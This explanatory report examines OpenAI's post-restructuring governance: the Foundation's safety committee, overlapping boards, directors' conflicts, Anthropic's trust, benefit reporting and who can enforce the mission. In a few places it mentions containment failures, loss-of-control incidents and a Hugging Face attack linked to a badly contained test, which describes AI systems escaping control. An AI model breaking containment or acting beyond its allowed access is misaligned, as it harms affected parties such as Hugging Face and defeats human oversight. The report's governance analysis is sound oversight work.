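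The best evidence of what the committee does is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that he had met no pushback.

So the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for something they badly wanted to refuse. Waiting for more test results costs the company far less than cancelling its main product of the year. The committee also has the power to order that cancellation, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen how the company would respond.

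The committee also depends on what people tell it. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier containment failures. If it did not, it could not have used its power to intervene when doing so could have done the most good.

Finding such problems takes time and expertise. OpenAI has thousands of employees, whereas the committee consists of part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the directors with oversight, although it had hired several people to make grants.

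The Foundation has both the right and the money to fix this. The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation staff, research and technology without charge when it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would probably own OpenAI shares and would expect to return to their old managers, so the Foundation should also hire some people of its own. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2% of what it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants.

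Bret Taylor's testimony in the same trial made some critics doubt that the Foundation sees oversight as its job. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

This answer was accurate about research staff, but it left out the Foundation's most important remaining power over the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". Because Taylor chairs both boards, one would expect him, more than anyone else, to describe the committee that way.

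### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter was the only director who sat solely on the Foundation's board until 9 September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. California and Delaware had required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early.

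The *OpenAI Report Card*, which a campaign critical of the company published about a year after the restructuring, calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum". That is true of the number of directors but a little harsh on the choice, since Christiano has the expertise relevant to safety oversight that Not For Private Gain had called for.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so when the Foundation's board decides who should run OpenAI Group, those nine are deciding whether to keep their own seats. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of the nine to join them to form a majority.

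The nine people who sit on both boards also have to switch between two sets of duties. Suppose OpenAI Group could earn an extra $5 billion a year by favouring advertisers in ChatGPT's answers. As directors of OpenAI Group, they could reasonably weigh the money against the harm to users. As directors of the Foundation, they would have to ask whether the plan served the mission and, if it did not, whether to replace themselves on OpenAI Group's board for approving it.

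The restructuring agreements require directors with both roles to attend annual training on this problem. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors to be independent of it. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

Some overlap between the boards is useful. Directors who sit on both know what the company is planning and can object early, whereas a completely separate board might learn of a problem only if someone reported it. The 2023 board's experience also suggests that directors need good relations with the staff they oversee. But these reasons hardly justify sharing nine directors when three or four would do.

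If the shared directors come to think mainly as OpenAI Group's directors, the Class N shares could shield the company's managers from investors and still leave the public unprotected from those managers. OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025 as a way to fend off a hostile bid from Musk, according to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain cites. The newspaper noted that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders.

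### Directors' outside interests

Directors can also have conflicts of interest through other businesses. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists further ties, many of them revealed by documents in the Musk case. According to the campaign, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a large contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Altman also has a stake in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and business partner of OpenAI. The campaign also says the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation.

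These interests do not prove that any deal was bad for OpenAI, which needs a lot of computing power and electricity and might have chosen the same suppliers anyway. People who know enough about AI to serve on its board also tend to have investments in the field. But a director with a stake in a supplier gains from OpenAI's rapid expansion even if he owns no OpenAI shares. A director who has invested in chips, for example, could lose money if OpenAI decided to train fewer models.

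The restructuring agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides who meets that standard. If employment is the only test, OpenAI easily complies, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain counts a majority of directors as having some tie to OpenAI's business. OpenAI could reduce the disagreement by publishing its standard for independence and the names of the directors who meet it.

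### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI's planned listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. A bidder who bought all the shares the Foundation does not own still could not appoint any directors, so the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe would fail without the Foundation's agreement.

The greater risk is that the Foundation agrees to give up some of its rights before the listing, because bankers or new investors want a more ordinary structure. The Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any material reduction in its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will both remain in force.

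Investors would also judge the committee's decisions every day through the share price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost stockholders $12.5 billion. If the Foundation held 20% of the shares, it would bear $2.5 billion of that loss. The committee is not allowed to consider stockholders' losses, but its members might persuade themselves that the Foundation's losses matter to the mission, because the money could have paid for medical research. The Foundation's warrant adds to this temptation because it rewards speed, as Not For Private Gain warns.

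A listing could also reduce the conflict. The Foundation could more easily sell some of its shares and buy other assets, so that its grants depended less on OpenAI's success. US securities law would also require OpenAI to disclose more about its dealings with companies its directors own.

PBC status gives directors a further defence against pressure from investors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter as an example. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as its owner. The directors of a PBC could also have considered the effect on the public. But the few listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are tiny compared with OpenAI, so they offer little evidence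 about how directors would behave with a trillion dollars at stake.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives a comparable role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic expects the trustees to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described two functions for the trust: choosing directors and advising the company on the benefits and risks of AI. Neither function lets the trustees halt a release. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or wait until they could elect different ones.

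In October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, or Form S-1, the document that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a plan with five classes of stock, including these four:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
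|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company, and would keep their majority of the votes even after giving most of those shares away. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Anthropic warns investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

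Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove the trust's trustees, which they call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a "failsafe". They wrote in May, before the S-1 became public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trust will be mostly insiders, some of whom it is supposed to oversee.

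If Anthropic faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, the directors chosen by its trust could try to dismiss the chief executive. The staff and founders could override the trust by a vote, so the staff would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did. The process would be more orderly than it was at OpenAI, but the outcome would probably be the same.

The trust would become more powerful if the founders left. Its Class T share has no expiry date, but the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company. The choice of trustees could then matter a great deal. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks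 suited to good governance rather than AI safety. OpenAI's two independent overseers, Kolter and Christiano, have more direct expertise than the trustees in how AI systems fail.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Main duty | Put the mission first | Balance the public's and stockholders' interests |
| Power over a model release | Can halt it through its committee | Acts through the directors it elects |
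| Financial interest | Shares and a warrant worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 | None for the trustees |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of 11 directors | A separate body |
| Who can push back | Two-thirds of stockholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's board each year | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's overseers have more legal power, while Anthropic's are more financially independent of the company. An ideal structure would probably provide both.

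### Whether the overseers should answer to investors

Fried and Reiter question whether such overseers should be able to override investors. They call the overseers "guardians" and describe them as "agents without principals" who answer only to themselves. Investors can judge ordinary directors by profits and replace them if they do badly. A mission to benefit society is too open-ended to provide a similar test, so nobody can easily reward guardians for success or tell when they have failed.

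Most critics worry that guardians will do too little, since they need investors' money and the goodwill of staff. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and harm the mission itself. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, to announce that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner.

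Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, so the directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Fried counts OpenAI in 2023 as the second such failure. The board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

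*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same five days, that the guardians were too weak. The two readings are compatible, because the board was strong enough to start a crisis but too weak to control how it ended. One could respond by limiting such boards' powers, as Fried and Reiter's analysis suggests, or by giving them better information, their own staff and a plan for the aftermath. Two failures are too few to show which is better, and Fried and Reiter themselves say the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for about two decades before it broke down.

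Defenders of guardians can also reply that the arrangement is meant to free guardians from investors' control. If investors could replace the Foundation's directors at will, the directors could hardly refuse them anything important. The directors still answer to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise them. Fried and Reiter use "accountability" to mean that investors can replace the guardians. They accept that Anthropic's kill switch makes the trust safer for investors but less able to protect the public.

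Their most serious objection is that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little, because competitors will take the opportunities those companies give up. That is probably right about products, since a less careful rival may sell something harmful that OpenAI refuses to sell. The objection is weaker for accidents, because if OpenAI's committee stops a badly contained test, no rival has a reason to run the same test in its place.

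A company's leaders may also matter more than its legal form. In February 2026, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although its mission has more elaborate legal protection than Anthropic's. This is only one case, and investors and the public cannot tell from it what either company's next chief executive would do.

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. At least in the United States, this would subject rivals to the same requirement and put careful companies at less of a disadvantage than if they acted alone. But the law would also have to settle who appoints the committee. If investors choose its members, they can replace anyone whose decisions cost them too much money. If the members choose their own successors, Fried and Reiter's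 objection applies to every AI startup in the country.

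## Reporting on the mission

Directors need facts about a mission to oversee it, and anyone who wants to judge the directors needs those facts too. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its stockholders on its public benefit, and OpenAI has also promised the public a report at least once a year. The restructuring was a year old in late October 2026, but by early December OpenAI did not appear to have published its first report or explained why it hadn't. Critics have made their own scorecards, though much of what they want to score is confidential.

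### What Delaware law requires

Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover how the company has promoted its public benefit and the best interests of those its conduct materially affects. For OpenAI Group, those affected would include ChatGPT's users and perhaps companies like Hugging Face.

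The statement must have four parts. Here are two ways a board could fill them in if it wanted to report on access to AI, with invented figures in the last column:

| Required part | Undemanding version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| The board's objectives | Bring AI to more people | Make AI as widely used in poor countries as in rich ones |
| The board's standards for measuring progress | Number of users | Use per adult in the poorest countries, divided by use per adult in the richest |
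| Objective facts under those standards | 1 billion users | 0.1, the same as two years ago |
| An assessment of success | Objective met | Objective not met |

Both columns could describe the same company in the same year, and both would comply with the law. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so a board that looked at the data first could nearly guarantee a good result. The law is stricter about the facts, which must be objective and based on the board's standards. A board could still drop a standard when results were bad, but a stockholder who compared two statements would notice.

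Section 366 does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it. A PBC's certificate of incorporation or bylaws may require it to report more often, make the statement public, or use a third party's standard or certification. OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025, so under section 366 alone it could wait until about October 2027 and then report only to its stockholders.

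Delaware does not generally require a PBC to issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public, though people often think it does. Ebrahim, for example, writes in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that a PBC must issue one. OpenAI Group must do so because of the restructuring agreements.

Nevada requires annual benefit reports from benefit corporations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The companies may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. Musk's AI company, xAI, became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, so any reporting duty lasted about a year. OpenAI Group would find it harder to give up that status quietly, because the Foundation would have to approve a change to the company's mission and notify California's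 attorney general beforehand.

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC and owes its stockholders the same statement. It was already a PBC in 2023, so at least one statement should have been due by now. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not have to negotiate a charity's restructuring with attorneys general, and it has no known duty to publish a report every year. Unless its certificate or bylaws require more, it can share the statement only with its stockholders. Under its planned share structure, these would include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could use the statement to judge the directors they elect. If either company listed on a stock market, anyone could buy a share and receive the statement, so keeping it confidential would be impractical.

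### OpenAI's first public report

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General also requires OpenAI Group to publicly release a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware's statement of no objection has a matching term. The memorandum does not set a due date, specify the report's contents or require an audit.

Whether OpenAI is late depends on how one reads "annually". If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due by 28 October 2026. If OpenAI only has to publish one report per calendar year, it has until 31 December. Companies tend to publish annual reports some months after the year they cover, so OpenAI may be planning to report on 2026 early in 2027. The first reading seems most natural, and Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the report was due soon.

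OpenAI has published safety documents for its models and a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the Foundation has described its grants. OpenAI might argue that these already count as reporting on its mission, but each covers one model, incident or programme, and none assesses the mission as a whole. The Foundation's announcements also can't fulfil a duty that belongs to OpenAI Group.

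Another problem with the wording is that OpenAI could "demonstrate" progress by listing the year's successes and leaving out bad news. Section 366 is better in this respect, because an assessment of success can conclude that there was none. OpenAI could meet both duties by publishing the four-part statement every year.

The attorney general may know more than the public. Under the memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its progress toward the mission. This arrangement may not be working well. In the November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen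 messages.

### What critics want the report to cover

Not For Private Gain's September assessment proposes eight topics for the first report:

| Topic | What OpenAI could disclose |
|---|---|
| Scope of "safety and security" | The wording of the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right |
| Use of the committee's authority | When and how it delayed models or required changes, and its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack |
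| Resources for the committee | Money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, in numbers |
| Warnings about incidents | How the company told the committee, and what the committee did |
| Directors' dual loyalties | Cases in which the two roles conflicted, and the decisions that followed |
| The promise to stop competing | Whether it stands, and any preparations to carry it out |
| A stock market listing | Whether the Foundation's and the committee's rights will survive it |
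| Directors' independence | The standard, the directors who meet it and the members of the independent committees |

Most of these questions would take little work to answer. OpenAI already has the contract and the list of independent directors, and could publish them in an afternoon unless they contain something confidential. An account of the committee's decisions would be riskier to publish, because it might reveal a weakness in a model or information a rival could use. OpenAI could publish the dates and general reasons first and the details later.

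All eight topics are about how OpenAI governs itself. A report covering all of them would help readers judge whether the Foundation can hold OpenAI Group to the mission, but they would learn very little from it about whether AI is making people better off. *Not For Private Gain* does ask, in an appendix, for an argument that the Foundation's grants are made fast enough and go to the most important opportunities. A report on the mission should also include figures on who uses OpenAI's products, what they gain, who is harmed and how often the company loses control of its models.

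### Scorecards from outside

Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI on each of 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. The assessment has five signatories, three from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and two from Encode AI, both advocacy groups. They compared the text of each commitment with public statements, news reports and court testimony:

| Rating | Commitments | Example | Basis for the rating |
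|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Publishing the Charter | Public documents or sworn testimony |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meeting the attorney general regularly | No sign of a breach |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers | Some measures taken, but lawsuits and experts call them inadequate |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety issues | Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack |
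| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Setting up committees of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
| To be determined | 2 | Publishing the annual report | Deadline still ahead in September |

OpenAI kept 65% of its commitments if those presumed kept are counted, but only 25% if they aren't. The gap is the table's most useful result because it shows how much of the higher figure depends on trust. Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board has since settled one of the two undecided commitments in OpenAI's favour.

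Neither percentage would make a good grade, because keeping the headquarters in California counts for as much as the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, which matters far more to the mission. *Not For Private Gain* gives no total, which is sensible.

The rating on safety decisions is the hardest to defend. That commitment governs what directors may consider, but the evidence offered against OpenAI is that things went wrong. Directors who thought only of the mission could still have misjudged a test. Minutes of the board's discussions would be much better evidence, but nobody outside has them, so the rating relies heavily on the qualifier "potentially". In November 2025 the group, Not For Private Gain, called the final restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

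The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 is blunter. It is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that, according to the Economic Security Project, has asked California's attorney general for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The card grades OpenAI by subject and links its verdicts to news stories and court documents. On nonprofit control, it finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. On safety, it finds that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

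Readers can check many of the card's claims, and some are inaccurate or disputed. The card lists four teams as dissolved "since" the restructuring, which was only a year old, but its longer explanation spreads the four over roughly two years. OpenAI also denies dissolving the most recent of them, its preparedness team. The card states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly, but the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs and doesn't mention staff for the committee. The criticism of the overlapping boards is better supported, because OpenAI publishes the names of its directors.

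The Future of Life Institute compares more companies in less depth. For the company structure indicator in its AI Safety Index, it compiled a fact sheet on eight developers from their own statements, legal documents and press reports. It describes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic as uncommon, and lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. The eighth, xAI, continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for a year after it stopped being one.

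Outsiders can verify nearly everything on such a sheet because legal form is a matter of record, but it reveals little about conduct. The OpenAI entry repeats the company's own description of how its mission and commercial success will advance together, which is a hope rather than a fact about its structure. The xAI entry is more useful because it compares what a company told a court with what it had filed.

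In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asks whether a company's structure affects its conduct at all. She wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic on their structures, their practices and how their missions can be enforced. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

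The need for capital partly supports this conclusion. Lévesque cites filings and market data showing that OpenAI lost about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. But the pressure varies. Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about four cents per dollar. The claim about "any" tension is also too strong, given that Anthropic resisted the Defense Department.

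Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of structure, because they differ in age, products and leadership. OpenAI's history may be more informative, since the same company has worked under three structures, though it also grew enormously in that time. A larger problem is that outsiders see the products a company releases but seldom the ones it holds back. OpenAI's committee had delayed models, for example, but the public learned this only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit. A comparison based on public conduct will therefore tend to miss some of the cases in which a company put its mission first.

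The scorecards also share sources. LASST's work on xAI is among the Future of Life Institute's references, and the *OpenAI Report Card* relies on Not For Private Gain for its doubts about the committee's staffing. Agreement between the scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate investigations would be.

Access to internal records would help more than another scorecard. The four groups that OpenAI admitted in November are examining its models, tests and monitoring from inside, but not how well the Foundation oversees the company. An auditor with similar access to board minutes and contracts could change most of the "presumed" ratings to a yes or a no without publishing the documents.

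### Turning a promise into an indicator

OpenAI Group has to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain treats staffing for oversight as a key indicator of whether OpenAI is serious, and rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant". OpenAI could reply that the committee has all the help it needs, and the disagreement can't be settled until someone decides how much help is enough.

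The committee could estimate how many staff it needs from the amount of work. Suppose it wants its own review of ten models or major internal systems a year, and each review takes two people six weeks. That is 120 person-weeks. Looking into 80 loss-of-control incidents at one person-week each adds 80, and two people following training runs full time add another 90, if each works 45 weeks a year. The total is 290 person-weeks, or about 6.4 people, so the committee would need at least seven.

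| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Adequate resources for oversight of OpenAI Group |
| Indicator | Full-time staff whose main job is to help the Safety and Security Committee, and whose pay and promotion OpenAI Group's managers do not control |
| Source | OpenAI's annual public report, checked against the Foundation's staff list and tax return |
| Baseline | None publicly known in September 2026 |
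| Failure | Fewer than seven on 30 June 2027, or no published figure |

The inputs are guesses, and OpenAI could replace them with the committee's real workload, but a critic who thinks seven is too low can now say which input is wrong. The baseline is also uncertain, because the committee may have had help that OpenAI never announced. Counting nondisclosure as failure addresses this by giving OpenAI a reason to publish the number. A rating of "presumed compliant" would reward it for publishing nothing.

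The Foundation's tax return includes a count of employees, but the return for 2025 became public only in December 2026. The staff list is a quicker way to check staffing, though it might not show who works on oversight and who works on grants.

If headcount became the target, OpenAI could meet it with seven junior employees who had no access to anything important. Also tracking how many requests from the Foundation's board OpenAI Group refuses would make that harder. The board has the last word on what it needs, so even one refusal would count as failure. OpenAI would also have to publish the number of requests, because there would be no refusals if the committee never asked for anything.

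Neither number shows whether the committee hears about problems in time. OpenAI could also report how long it takes to tell the committee about each serious incident, and count anything over 48 hours as a failure. In the Hugging Face case, the 48 hours would have started with the warning on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack.

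## Who can enforce a mission

If the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, someone would have to sue them, and only a few people can. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI has kept to its mission. Elon Musk's lawsuit might have answered the question, but it ended in May 2026 because he had sued too late. California sued OpenAI that November, but under consumer protection and nuisance law.

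| Enforcer | Grounds for acting | What it must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Misuse of a charity's assets or neglect of its purpose | Directors broke their duties, or assets went to something else | A court can block a deal, recover assets or remove directors |
| Donor | Breach of the terms of a gift | The gift had binding terms | A court can return money to the charitable purpose |
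| Stockholder of a PBC | Directors' failure to balance the three interests | The decision was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible | Usually a court order rather than damages |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Enrichment of insiders, or a substantial purpose that isn't charitable | The same | Taxes on insiders, or loss of the charity's tax exemption |
| Member of the public | Personal injury or loss, but not neglect of the mission | The company caused the harm | Compensation |

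### Attorneys general and the Foundation's own directors

California's attorney general can act even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* had to argue this point when it asked him to intervene, and it noted that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California. OpenAI has since signed a memorandum stating that he has authority over out-of-state charities and that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California, so it would now have trouble denying his jurisdiction.

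California's attorney general can also wait longer than most plaintiffs, because state law gives him ten years to bring a charitable trust case. In principle, he had until March 2029 to challenge OpenAI's capped-profit partnership of March 2019. His agreement not to object to the 2025 restructuring makes such a challenge much less likely, but that agreement depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

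The main weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can make an attorney general sue. The office supervises thousands of charities and may not find out what happens inside any one of them. In 1964, California's Supreme Court gave roughly that reason in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* for letting a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority. The minority wanted to stop the majority from turning the osteopathic college into a conventional medical school.

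If a court applied the same rule to OpenAI, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could, without needing a majority, sue the nine directors who sit on both boards. They would also know much more than an attorney general about the board's discussions. A director who sued would probably ruin his relationship with the company, so this is a last resort.

### Stockholders

OpenAI Group's stockholders have a separate right to sue under Delaware's law on PBCs. Section 367 allows a suit over the directors' duty to balance only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares, which would be worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough, but an ordinary employee would need many colleagues to join the suit.

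A stock market listing would make the threshold much lower. For a listed company, it is 2% of shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the same valuation, $2 million is about 0.00016% of OpenAI Group, a stake that many employees and small funds could reach.

A lawsuit would still be hard to win. Under section 365, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose OpenAI Group's board could release a chatbot feature that earned $3 billion a year but made some users more dependent on it. If the board read the research first, it would almost certainly win in court whether it approved or rejected the feature. Directors also owe no duty under section 365 to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

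A stockholder would have a better chance by showing that directors had a conflict of interest, for example because they owned shares in a supplier. Owning shares in the PBC does not by itself make a director conflicted. Even a successful plaintiff would usually get an order rather than money. Delaware companies can protect their directors from paying damages for breaches other than disloyalty or bad faith, and a disinterested director's failure to balance counts as neither unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

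The rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues could be easier to enforce. Section 367 restricts suits over balancing, but this rule forbids balancing, so a stockholder with far less than 2% could argue that the threshold doesn't apply. No court seems to have ruled on such an argument, and few investors would want to sue directors for giving investors' returns too much weight. But if the company went public, an advocacy group could buy a share and sue.

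### The tax authority and the public

The IRS can tax insiders who take too much from a charity. If the Foundation overpaid an executive by $10 million, the executive would owe $2.5 million in tax and have to repay the excess or face a much larger tax. This rule works well against theft and inflated salaries, but it doesn't help if directors release a dangerous model without paying themselves anything.

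For more serious failures, the IRS can revoke the charity's exemption. That would mostly hurt the people the charity is supposed to help. If the Foundation lost its exemption and then sold $10 billion of shares, it could owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax, assuming nearly all of the price was profit, and would have that much less to give away. OpenAI Group's tax status would not change.

Members of the public can complain to the IRS or petition an attorney general, but generally can't force either to act. They also can't sue under the restructuring memorandum, because only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it. A family that believes ChatGPT harmed a child can sue over the harm, and Hugging Face could sue over the attack on its servers. Neither could ask a court to decide whether OpenAI is fulfilling its mission, even though that mission is to benefit all of humanity.

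Petitions can still have an effect. OpenAI's lawyers wrote their May 2025 letter defending the restructuring in reply to one. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind several later petitions, has asked the attorney general to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders own shares. According to ArcaMax, the coalition bases this request on a section of California's corporate code that sets out how a charity must approve deals in which its insiders have an interest. This argument is sensible because a court can check whether a board followed a procedure without first deciding what benefits humanity.

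### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed 21 claims, including racketeering, false advertising and breaches of competition law. The main claim to reach the jury was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone holds property they must use for a stated charitable purpose, and Musk argued that his donations had created one.

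To win, Musk had to show that his communications with Altman and Greg Brockman had set binding terms for his gifts, and that the two men broke those terms by building a commercial company. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

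OpenAI replied that Musk had given the money without conditions and that it had needed a new structure to compete with Google DeepMind. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman told the jury Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. They said he sued only after starting a competitor.

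OpenAI also invoked its mission in counterclaims it filed against Musk in April 2025. It argued that his campaign, including a "fake takeover bid", threatened its ability to govern itself to serve its mission, and asked the court to stop him (OpenAI, 2025).

The case turned on dates. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust, so he needed to show that the breach had happened, or that he had first had reason to know of it, after 5 August 2021. The two sides started the clock at different events:

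| Starting event | Three years later | Musk's suit in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sets up the capped-profit partnership, March 2019 | March 2022 | More than two years late |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | In time |

Before trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on the ground that Musk sued too late, because the date was a disputed fact for the jury. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed because it depended on the main claim, Local News Matters explains.

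The jury made no finding on whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it, so OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went too far when he said the verdict confirmed that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". Savitt also called the decision "substantive" rather than technical. He had a point about Musk, because the jury rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued. Time limits also serve a good purpose, since investors and staff had relied on OpenAI's structure for years.

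*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis by Goldman's colleague Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak. Musk might well have lost on the merits. Even if he had won, the judgment would have concerned the terms of his gifts, and OpenAI could have complied with those terms and still built AGI that harmed people.

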